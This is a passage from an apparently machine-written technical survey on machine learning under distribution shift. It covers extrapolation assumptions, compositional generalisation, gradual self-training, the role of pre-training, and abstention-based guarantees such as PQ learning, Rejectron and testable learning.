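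Lee, An and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, match class names instead of image features. They start from CLIP, which was trained to match images with text and can classify photographs given only a list of class names. In a pilot study, they gave CLIP the true list of test classes, and it beat earlier universal domain adaptation methods without further training. So much of the problem is finding out which classes the test data contain.

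Their method builds the list as follows:

1. Ask a model that generates text from images to name the object in each test image, using five differently worded questions and a majority vote.
2. Remove synonyms of training classes with WordNet, a dictionary database.
3. Use CLIP to remove names that fit the image about as well as a training class does, such as "Panasonic" for a monitor.
4. Drop names that occur rarely across the test data.

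CLIP then chooses between the training classes and the remaining new names, and an image that gets a new name counts as unknown. The usual measure is the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on shared classes and accuracy at recognising unknowns. A model with 90% accuracy on shared classes and 50% on unknowns scores about 64%, and one that never labels an image unknown scores zero. Across four benchmarks, the method improved on earlier methods by an average of 7.9% in H-score and 6.1% in H³-score, which also takes into account how well a model groups the unknown images. Further training on the model's own confident predictions added 1.6% to both.

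The last filter treats rare names as mistakes, so it can also delete a private class that is in fact rare. Images of that class would then receive one of the remaining names, possibly that of a training class.

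## Extrapolating by structural assumptions and pre-training

Several feature matchings can fit the data equally well, so a learner needs an assumption about the labelling rule to choose between them. The assumption may come from knowledge of the problem, the design of the model or earlier training on other data.

### Lines, slopes and noise

In the partial-overlap example, the training data cover [0,2], and the labels between 2 and 3 are missing. If the true rule is a straight line plus random noise, the training data determine it everywhere, and the only remaining problem is precision. The standard error of the fitted line is lowest at 1, the centre of the training inputs. It is twice as large at 2 and about 3.6 times as large at 3. More training data reduce the error at all three points.

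Richer families of functions are harder to extrapolate. *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (Hay and Sharon, 2024) defines a condition number that measures the difficulty of estimating a function on one domain from samples on another. If a fitted polynomial is within 0.01 of the true one on [0,2], its error at 3 can reach 0.02 for a straight line, 0.07 for a quadratic and 3.62 for a fifth-degree polynomial. In principle, the data on [0,2] determine all three polynomials, but extrapolating the fifth-degree one would require an extremely accurate fit.

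A limit on the slope is a weaker assumption. Suppose the label is x² on the training interval and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Since the label at 2 is 4, the label at any x beyond 2 lies between 4 − L(x − 2) and 4 + L(x − 2). With L = 6, the range is 1 to 7 at 2.5 and −2 to 10 at 3. These ranges include both earlier continuations, the one that follows x² to 9 and the one that levels off at 4. L must be at least 4, the steepest slope in the training data, but the data can't give an upper limit.

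If the learner knows only that labels never decrease as the input grows, labels beyond the training range could be anything from 4 upwards. *Engression* (2023) points out that two increasing functions can agree on the training range and differ by any amount outside it. It therefore assumes that noise is added to the input, Y = g(X + η), rather than to the output. Suppose g(x) = x² and η lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The labels at input 2 then range from 2.25 to 6.25, which reveals g as far as 2.5. Because g is increasing, the learner can match the highest labels to the largest noise values. Noise added to the output would reveal nothing about g beyond 2. The training data give some evidence about which kind of noise is present, because noise added to the input makes labels vary more where g is steeper.

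Even if a learner makes no explicit assumption about labels outside the training support, the choice of model implies one. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that standard feedforward networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, quickly become linear in any direction away from the origin. Such a network fitted to x² on [0,2] might continue with a slope near 4 and predict about 8 at x = 3. This prediction would be about 1 too low if the labels keep following x², and about 4 too high if they stay at 4 beyond x = 2.

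### New combinations of familiar parts

When there are several inputs, a test case can be new only because of how it combines familiar values. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie on [0,2], and the training data cover the whole square except the corner where both exceed 1. If test inputs are uniform on the square, c is 3/4. If the rule is additive, f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), every missing label follows from three that the training data contain:

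f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0)

If those three labels are 3, 4 and 1, the missing one is 6. The functions f₁ and f₂ can have any shape on [0,2]. But additivity gives no information about values above 2, so it doesn't help in the original example with one input.

*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves that additive models can extrapolate when the distribution of each feature, or group of features, stays roughly the same but their joint distribution changes. The features' covariance must be well-conditioned, which rules out features that nearly duplicate each other. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, their effects can't be separated, even if the data contain every value of each. The rules f = x₁ and f = x₂ fit the training data equally well, but at the new input (0, 2) the first predicts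 0 and the second predicts 2.

Additivity can also be false even when every training example is consistent with it. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, consider the product x₁x₂, where each input is 1 or −1 and at least one of the two is 1 in every training example. On those examples, the product equals the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1. They cite earlier work showing that several kinds of model, including a transformer, learn that sum when there are many other, irrelevant inputs. At the unseen input (−1, −1), the product is 1 but that sum is −3.

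Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, extend the argument beyond sums. They assume that the data come from separate components joined by a known composition function:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Their theorem has two main conditions on the training support. It must include every value of each component that occurs at test time, and enough combinations to reveal what each component does. In their example, the components are two coloured shapes and C draws one over the other. If the shapes always overlap heavily, part of the one behind is never visible, even if every position and colour occurs in training.

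They trained models to draw such images from a description of both shapes. One training set sampled all combinations at random. In the other, one shape always kept its standard form while the other varied. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than the average image:

| Training combinations | Model | Similar test images | All combinations |
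|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Single network | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| One shape varied at a time | Single network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One shape varied at a time | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |

The single network fitted its training data well but didn't learn how the images were composed. The compositional model had that structure built in, so its success doesn't show that a model could learn it from such data.

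*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a related condition for concepts arranged in a hierarchy, under which a new combination is predictable if the inputs to each lower-level part stay within the range they have under some combination in the training support. Training then has to cover the inputs to each part rather than whole examples. Generalization also depends on what the model has learned about those parts. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) finds that image generators handle new combinations less well when training gives them coarse or incomplete information about the factors.

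Predicting how inputs interact requires stronger assumptions when the training data vary only one input at a time, as in tests of single drugs. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) adds interaction terms of the form g(βᵀx + η) to an additive model, with the noise η again inside the function. Suppose the response depends on the total dose plus noise, and each drug is tested alone up to a dose of 1. Single-drug tests then provide information about g between 1 and 2 only through patients with large positive noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5, dose plus noise reaches 2 or more in about 2.3% of responses at a dose of 1. The theory guarantees that enough data would determine the response to both drugs together, but a real dataset may contain few of the relevant observations. In tests that included drug combinations, the method predicted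 unseen combinations on which standard neural networks did poorly. The researchers acknowledge that their neural-network implementation doesn't enforce all the theory's assumptions.

Some models may learn an additive structure themselves. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove a result about linear classifiers on top of a network's features, for yes-or-no concepts and standard training. Suppose the classifiers transfer to every combination of concepts and give the same probabilities whichever valid training subset they use. Then the features must be a sum of one vector per concept, and changes in different concepts must point in perpendicular directions. With six concepts of ten values each, such a structure would describe a million combinations with 60 vectors.

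In pre-trained vision models, such sums explained between 0.4 and 0.6 of the variation in the features relevant to the concepts, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Uselis and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on other combinations. Models whose features were closer to additive had higher accuracy, but this correlation doesn't show that additivity caused the higher accuracy.

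### Bridging the gap with unlabelled data

Unlabelled data from distributions between the training and test distributions can also help, if the classes stay separate along the way. Suppose training inputs with label 1 lie on [0,0.5] and those with label 0 on [1.5,2]. Both groups then move right by 0.2 in each of five steps, ending at [1,1.5] and [2.5,3]. The original classifier, with its boundary at 1, gives every final input label 0 and is wrong on half of them. But after the first step it still labels both groups correctly, and refitting it to those predicted labels moves the boundary to 1.2, the middle of the new gap. Repeating this after each step moves the boundary to 2 by the fifth, where the classifier makes no errors.

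This method is gradual self-training, which Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed and tested. On Portraits, a collection of American high-school photographs labelled by gender, training used photographs from 1905 to 1935 and testing used those from 1969 to 1973. On rotating MNIST, digits turned gradually from at most 5 degrees to between 55 and 60. The accuracies, in percent, were:

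| Method | Synthetic clusters | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on test inputs only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled inputs together | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The third row used the same intermediate data as the fourth, so most of the gain on the digits came from using that data in order. Regularisation also mattered, because without it a model already fits its own labels, and training on them does little to move its boundary. In a separate comparison on rotating MNIST, accuracy was 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without it.

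Gradual self-training needs the intermediate inputs themselves to change gradually. In another test, each step replaced a twentieth of the upright digits with digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The class proportions and the mixture changed smoothly, but no images had intermediate angles. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as self-training on the test inputs alone.

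Kumar and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the previous loss by at most 2/(1 − ρR), plus terms for sampling error and for the best achievable loss. Here ρ is the largest distance that a point moves, and 1/R is the margin between the boundary and the data. In the interval example, ρ is 0.2 and 1/R is 0.5, so the factor is about 3.3 per step, or about 400 over five steps. Errors can in fact grow exponentially in the worst case, though a perfect classifier with unlimited data stays perfect.

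Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the exponential growth with a bound of the form

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

where ε₀ is the initial error, T the number of steps, n the number of examples per step and Δ the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring distributions. The product TΔ is the length of the path, so the bound favours a short path with a moderate number of steps. However, their proof relies on a lemma that limits how much any one classifier's error can change between two distributions, in proportion to the distance between them. Applying the lemma directly to the training and test distributions gives the unadapted classifier a similar bound, because the direct distance is at most TΔ. The result therefore doesn't explain why gradual adaptation beats leaving the classifier alone.

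Label propagation, which Cai and colleagues analysed in 2021, can also spread labels within a single set of test inputs. It gives neighbouring inputs the same label, so a label can reach every input in a connected group. In the partial-overlap example, the test inputs fill [1,3] without a gap, so a label known near 2 would spread to 3. If the true label changed at 2.5, this would mislabel a quarter of the test inputs. If the test inputs beyond 2 instead formed a separate group on [2.6,3], no label would reach them. Like relaxed alignment, label propagation therefore needs each connected cluster to have a single label and reach into the covered part.

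### Pre-training and the starting point

Pre-training means training a model on a large general dataset before fine-tuning it on a particular task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about what the first stage can contribute to logistic regression. Suppose that all training inputs lie in a subspace W of the input space and that the training loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent from initial weights w₀ converges to

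ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W)

where w* depends only on the training data. As in the earlier result on weighted linear regression, each update is a combination of training inputs, so the perpendicular part never changes.

For example, suppose one feature measures darkness and is 0 in every training photograph. If its weight starts at 2, it is still 2 after training, and a photograph with darkness 1 scores 2 points higher than the same scene by day. A random starting weight changes the scores of night photographs arbitrarily, whereas pre-training on night photographs could provide a suitable weight. The starting weight does not affect predictions for daytime photographs.

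The theorem concerns directions in which the training data doesn't vary, rather than ranges of values it leaves out. In the interval example, inputs on [0,2] vary along the only direction there is, so every starting point leads to the same logistic model, even on (2,3], and pre-training would make no difference. But large networks aren't linear, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested experimentally whether pre-training helps only outside the training support.

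They measured effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy expected from its performance on ordinary data. The expectation comes from a line fitted to models without pre-training. They first made four artificial shifts of ImageNet:

- half of the training images have a tint tied to their class, while test tints are random
- half of the classes are rare in training and common at test time
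- test images have tints that never occur in training
- test images are upside down

Pre-training gave almost no effective robustness on the first two shifts, which stay within the training support, but substantial effective robustness on the other two. Pre-training did begin to help within the support when the share of training images with a class-specific tint rose from 50% to 90%. Other tints were then so rare that they were close to missing from the training support.

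The researchers then compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pre-trained ones. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original, no pre-trained model gained more than 1.80% in effective robustness. The largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. Some of these pre-trained models gained much more on ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes.

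To test the explanation, the researchers used a classifier to estimate the ratio of training density to test density for each shifted image, and counted images with a ratio below 0.2 as out-of-support. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, pre-training helped much more on out-of-support images than on the rest. The difference remained after they adjusted for image difficulty.

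The split is cruder than the one in the theory. A ratio of 0.19 means thin coverage rather than missing support, and the classifier can use differences unrelated to the label. It also marked only 162 sketches as in-support and 50,727 as out-of-support. On ImageNet-V2 it marked 8,080 of 10,000 images as out-of-support, yet pre-training barely helped on either part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images are harder rather than a new kind of image. If so, being outside the estimated support isn't enough for pre-training to help, because the model must also be failing due to poor extrapolation.

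Their rule of thumb is that pre-training can help with extrapolation but doesn't correct dataset bias. They suggest using pre-training for extrapolation and a small, carefully chosen fine-tuning set for the bias. They tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond, so a model can predict hair colour partly from gender. They took 32 photographs of women and edited a copy of each to give the woman the opposite hair colour. In the resulting 64 examples, the other attributes carried no information about hair colour.

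A pre-trained model fine-tuned on these 64 images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, including on men. The same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had little effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but needed many more examples to approach the same accuracy. The researchers chose training settings by averaging results over 32 such sets from a pool of 16,000 images, so the experiment used more data than the 64 images alone.

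The two remedies also worked together on satellite photographs. Pre-training corrected largely different mistakes from retraining the last layer on data balanced by region, and combining them corrected most of both sets. Pre-training can also do harm. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a model pre-trained on ImageNet that remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a task without them, while a model trained from scratch was not sensitive to them.

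### The support of web-scale data

In these experiments, "out-of-support" means outside the support of the fine-tuning data. A sketch unlike anything in ImageNet may still resemble images in the pre-training data. If the pre-training data in the interval example covered [0,3], the combined support would include every test input, and success beyond 2 would no longer be evidence that a model can extrapolate. The pre-training data may still lack the labels needed for a later task, since web images usually come with captions instead of that task's classes.

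*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million image-text pairs. Using a strict classifier, it found that at least 7.9% of the images, about 16 million, were renditions such as drawings and paintings. The figure for ImageNet was 0.4%. An earlier study had removed images that closely resembled the test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

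They then built a training set of 57 million natural images, without renditions, and CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when trained on it. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles came from having seen those styles. This offers another explanation for the large gains on ImageNet Sketch, but it doesn't undermine the advice to use pre-training, because a user who needs a model to recognise sketches benefits either way.

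For language models, the support is even harder to establish. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) studies instructions that the pre-training distribution never pairs with the task at hand. It points out that even a complete search of the training text would show only that a pairing didn't occur in that sample, not that its probability was zero. For instance, if a pairing is absent from a billion independent samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about three in a billion. The paper's theory also needs assumptions about how the model scores unsupported instructions.

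### Language models outside their training support

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by controlling the training data, for example by removing a particular usage from the text and testing whether the model can still handle it. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) reports that in most studies of this kind, language models generalised to usages with little or no direct evidence in training. The remaining text still contains related words and constructions, so these cases are more like the missing corner of the square than the interval beyond 2.

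*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) varied how strongly particular tokens, the units of text a model reads, were tied to particular roles in a rule during training. It then tested the models with the roles reversed. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, models generalised well if tokens had no preferred role in training, but failed if each token always had the same role. With a larger vocabulary, models succeeded however strongly tokens were tied to roles, even when the test used only token-role pairings that training had excluded. A plausible reason is that the rule becomes easier to learn than a long list of individual tokens and their roles.

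Results on writing programs are less favourable. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) used a formal grammar to control which programs occurred in training, then tested changes in their frequencies separately from programs outside the training support. Training on programs that were more diverse in both form and behaviour raised the share of unfamiliar problems solved on the first attempt from about 10% to about 19%. The paper concludes that transformers struggle with syntax outside their training support and suggests search techniques as a remedy.

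*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) proposes perturbing the text during training, much as *Engression* puts noise inside the function. The argument applies to test text that the perturbations can connect to the training text, so the perturbations must preserve the relevant meaning.

The choice of training data can also change how a much larger model generalises. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) continued training a partly trained OLMo3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on three subsets of the pre-training data. With randomly chosen data, the model kept switching between matching surface patterns and generalising. Data selected to encourage either behaviour made that behaviour more stable. The paper describes the experiment as preliminary, and the researchers used the same test to select the data and to measure the result,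 so it is unclear whether such selection would improve generalisation on other tasks.

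## Abstaining where the training data give no guidance

A structural assumption allows a model to predict outside the training support, but no training example can show whether the assumption holds there. The model can instead abstain and leave the input to a person or another system. A model that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so a guarantee has to limit both errors and abstentions.

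### Abstention on training and test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call their framework PQ learning, after the distribution P of training inputs and the distribution Q of test inputs. P and Q may overlap in any way or not at all. The learner gets labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. One rule f labels both, and the learner knows a class of rules C that contains f. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h answers. Given enough examples, two rates must add up to at most a chosen ε, with high probability:

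- abstention on training inputs, P(x not in S)
- error on test inputs, Q(x in S and h(x) ≠ f(x))

It may seem odd to limit abstention on P when the model will be used on Q. But no learner can promise to abstain rarely on Q, because the training data may say nothing about the test labels, as in the impossibility theorems. The limit on P instead makes the learner answer where it has evidence. It also limits abstention on Q indirectly:

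abstention on Q ≤ abstention on P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the area between the two density curves. If training inputs are uniform on [0,2] and test inputs are uniform on [s, s+2], the distance is s/2, so the bound rises steadily as the intervals move apart and reaches 1 when they no longer overlap. In the partial-overlap example, s is 1 and (2,3] contains half of the test inputs, so a model that abstains on all of (2,3] abstains half the time.

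Total variation also counts surplus data, which give no reason to abstain. A second bound by Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this. Where the density ratio is at most B, the abstentions on Q are at most B times those on P, so abstention on Q is at most 1 − c plus B times abstention on P, with B the largest ratio on the covered part. If the learner abstains on 1% of training inputs, the two bounds for the intervals in the first table are:

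| Case | Total variation bound | Density ratio bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 26% | 1.5% |
| Wider training | 51% | 2% |
| Wider test | 51% | 50.5% |
| Partial overlap | 51% | 51% |
| Disjoint | 100% | 100% |

Thin coverage weakens the second bound. In the earlier example, where 1% of training inputs and half of test inputs fall in (1,2], B is 50. By abstaining on that whole interval, a learner could abstain on half of test inputs but only 1% of training inputs.

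### The Rejectron algorithm

The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs to decide where to abstain. Suppose the true rule gives label 1 on some interval and 0 elsewhere, and every training example has label 0. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs, and all the test inputs might fall in that gap. A learner given the test inputs can abstain in every gap containing more than k of them and predict 0 elsewhere. The true interval lies inside one gap, so the learner makes at most k errors on those inputs.

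Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes:

1. Fit a classifier h to the training data with as few errors as possible.
2. Search C for a rival that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever the two disagree and return to step 2.
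4. Otherwise stop, and use h on all inputs that remain.

An ordinary training routine can do the search. With n training examples, the learner builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training input, labelled by h, and one copy of each remaining test input, with h's label flipped. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset is the strongest rival. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

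Suppose C consists of intervals and, in the partial-overlap example, the training labels are 0 up to 1.5 and 1 from there to 2. The fitted interval might end at 2, but one ending at 3 would fit the training data equally well. The two disagree on (2,3], so Rejectron abstains there. If the 1s instead run from 0.5 to 1.5, any interval that contains them and a point beyond 2 must also contain the 0s in between. Rejectron then finds no interval that fits the training data well and disagrees on (2,3], so it answers 0 there. It can therefore answer on uncovered inputs when the class determines their labels, but those answers are right only if the true rule is an interval.

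The true rule f agrees with h on the training data, so it is always a candidate for comparison with h. If the two disagreed on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs, the algorithm would not have stopped. Abstention on P is low because Rejectron never removes a training input, and a sufficiently simple set that contains n random inputs from P must contain most of P.

The exact bound depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. With n training and n test inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, abstention on P is at most ε* and error on Q at most 2ε*, where

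ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For intervals, 10,000 labelled training examples and 10,000 unlabelled test inputs limit abstention to 13% and error to 26%, with 95% confidence. With a million of each, the limits fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. Without a shift, the error would shrink roughly as d/n instead of √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension of the class and n is the number of labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. For those classes, reaching 1% takes on the order of 10,000d labelled examples instead of 100d.

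Rejectron makes few errors even when an adversary who has seen h can replace any of the test inputs, and it abstains on few of the inputs that the adversary leaves unchanged. Label noise is more harmful. If the best rule in C is wrong on a share η of both training and test cases, no learner can guarantee error and abstention rates both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

The error rate in these guarantees is a share of all test inputs, including those on which the model abstains. If a model abstains on 95% of inputs and errs on 2%, then 40% of its answers are wrong. Someone who relies on the answers would need a much smaller ε when the overlap is small.

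### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. One test set was half lower-case and half upper-case letters, which made it a wider-test problem with c = 1/2. For the other test set, an adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and filled half the set with 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image.

The experiments used the simplest version of URejectron, a variant that decides where to abstain without using labels. The full version looks for two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. In the intervals example, it would abstain on (2,3] whatever the training labels were, so it can abstain unnecessarily. The tested version only trained a model to distinguish training images from test images and abstained on those it confidently identified as test images. At a suitable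 threshold, it rarely abstained on training letters and had a low error rate on each test set.

SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, did just as well on the upper-case letters. It abstained on 46% of that test set, almost always on upper-case letters, and misclassified 0.8% of the rest. On the adversarial set, its reported error rate was 77%. This experiment therefore shows a need for test inputs only when an adversary repeats known mistakes.

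The test inputs often aren't available before the model has to answer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that reviewing a batch afterwards can still help, for example by revealing a cluster of unusual lung scans from a new disease. They also warn that the model may abstain mostly on groups that the training data underrepresent. They advise against using PQ learning to classify gender from faces, and prefer more diverse training data or no machine learning at all.

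Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on the penalty for it. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign a fixed penalty to each abstention. Their loss bound is the usual bound without a shift plus that penalty times the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. If the penalty is 0.2 for an abstention and 1 for an error, the shift adds 0.1 to the bound in the partial-overlap example. Guessing at random between two labels on the uncovered half would add 0.25 to the expected loss.

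### Computational cost

Rejectron's search requires the rule with the fewest errors on data with arbitrary labels, a problem that is NP-hard for some very simple classes. Kalai and Kanade showed in their earlier paper that a weaker routine is enough, a "reliable" learner that tolerates noise in only one direction. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier to the training data and take the inputs that it labels 0.
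2. Mix training inputs from this part, with their own labels, with test inputs from the same part, all labelled 1.
3. Learn a rule that almost never gives label 1 to an example labelled 0 and otherwise finds as many 1s as it can.
4. Abstain where this rule predicts 1, and repeat until it finds few further test inputs.
5. Do the same with the labels exchanged for the inputs that the original classifier labels 1.

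The true rule never gives label 1 to an example labelled 0 in this mixture. So as long as the true rule gives label 1 to many test inputs that the classifier labels 0, the reliable learner can find a region to remove.

Splitting the inputs by predicted label is necessary. In the earlier example with training points u and −u and new test points v and −v, the learner should abstain on v and −v. A line through the origin puts opposite points on opposite sides, so it cannot separate the new pair from the old one. After the split, each part contains one old point and one new point, and a line through the origin can separate them.

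Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any PQ learner yields a reliable learner, so the two problems are equally hard up to polynomial factors. Parities, which equal 1 when a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of 1s, are easy to PQ learn. If 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0, then their bitwise sum, 101, must have label 1. The learner abstains only on inputs that are not sums of training inputs. Conjunctions, which equal 1 when every bit in a chosen set is 1, are much harder. An efficient PQ learner for them would also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions, and researchers have sought one since 1984.

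### Accepting or rejecting the whole test sample

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) consider a coarser decision. Their learner either accepts the whole test sample and outputs a classifier, or rejects the sample. If it accepts, the classifier's test error must be at most ε. It must accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. Both requirements must hold with high probability.

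Their most general method compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k input values. If any test moment differs noticeably from its training value, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so if enough moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the test data. The method works for classes in which every rule lies between two low-degree polynomials with a small average squared gap on the training distribution.

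The learner need not accept when the distributions differ, even if the training data cover every test input. The training and test means differ in every row of the first table, so a learner that compared only means would reject all five, including exact match and wider training.

A second method works for halfspaces, the rules that a linear classifier can represent. The learner estimates the boundary and checks that few test inputs fall where slightly different boundaries would disagree. This takes polynomial time when the boundary passes through the origin and the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For some classes, testing makes learning much slower. Ordinary learning of convex sets from d-dimensional Gaussian inputs takes time exponential in about √d, whereas any learner that also tests for shift needs time exponential in d.

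Without assumptions about the training distribution, the two frameworks are equally hard. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turns a learner that rejects whole samples into a PQ learner. When the learner rejects, it has distinguished training inputs from test inputs, and the reduction uses that distinction to divide the input space. It keeps dividing each region until the learner accepts there or nearly all the region's probability comes from one of the distributions. The PQ learner abstains in regions with mostly test probability and can give any answer where test inputs are rare. The regions where the learner accepts, those with mostly test probability and those with few test inputs roughly correspond to the covered, uncovered and surplus parts, respectively.

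It follows that even halfspaces are hard for testable learners without an assumption about the training inputs. The same paper gives an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces. This learner is allowed to request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the test data.

### Filtering the test inputs

Moment matching can reject an entire test sample after a shift much smaller than ε. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure that instead removes only the test inputs that cause the rejection. The procedure looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. It then removes the test inputs in the region where the square exceeds a threshold, and repeats the search. The threshold is chosen so that the region has much higher probability under the test distribution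 than under the training distribution.

In the partial-overlap example, the average of (x − 1)² is 1/3 on the training inputs and 4/3 on the test inputs, a ratio of 4. For a suitable fourth-degree polynomial, the average of the square is over 2,600 times as large on the test inputs as on the training inputs, and the square exceeds 1 only for inputs above 2. If the learner may abstain on 10% of training inputs, the procedure allows a ratio of up to about 1,000. It would therefore not use x − 1 to remove any inputs, but it could use the fourth-degree polynomial to remove those in (2,3].

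This gave the first PQ learners for these classes whose running time is polynomial in the number of inputs d when ε and the complexity of the rule are fixed. A version that judges the whole sample must accept shifts of total variation up to order ε. The running times are:

| Class | Training inputs | Whole-sample decision | PQ learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, no label noise | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) | d^O(log 1/ε) |
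| Halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε⁴) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

These running times are polynomial only in a formal sense. With 10 inputs and ε = 0.1, d^(1/ε²) is 10^100. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) proves a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for whole-sample learning of noisy halfspaces by algorithms that use the data only through averages. The bound applies under a stricter requirement than usual, that the test error exceed λ by at most ε, where λ is the smallest total of training and test error for any one rule. The usual requirement also allows the best rule's training error on top of λ. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of cases and nothing has shifted, the usual limit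 on test error is 15% + ε and the stricter one is 10% + ε.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends efficient PQ learning to more classes. Its method requires only the average gap between the two enclosing polynomials to be small, not the average squared gap. The filter uses the classifier's predictions as well as the inputs. Among inputs that the classifier labels 1, it searches for a polynomial with a much larger average contribution in the test data than in the training data, and then does the same for label 0.

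The filter can't require these averages to match, because they can differ even when the training data cover every test input. Suppose training inputs are uniform on [−1,1], test inputs are uniform on [0,1], and the classifier predicts 1 for inputs of 0 or more. It then predicts 1 for half of the training inputs and all of the test inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore require only that the test averages be at most 1/η times the training averages, where η is the permitted abstention on training inputs.

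For DNF formulas with s terms over uniform bits, at constant error and abstention rates, the running time falls from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s). Ignoring constants, the exponent for a million terms drops from 1,000 to about 190, which still makes the running time far too long for any computer. Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces can now be learned in polynomial time for a broad family of bell-shaped training distributions, where there was no earlier PQ result.

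Abstaining less also weakens the error guarantee when labels are noisy, because the bound divides training errors by η. If a rule has the lowest training error in its class, 1%, and no test error, then the bound at η = 10% allows errors on 20% of test inputs, plus ε. This restricts the guarantees to problems that a simple rule fits almost perfectly. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends whole-sample testing to regression with simple neural networks, but these are still much simpler than the large networks in common use.

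### Stopping during a sequence of actions

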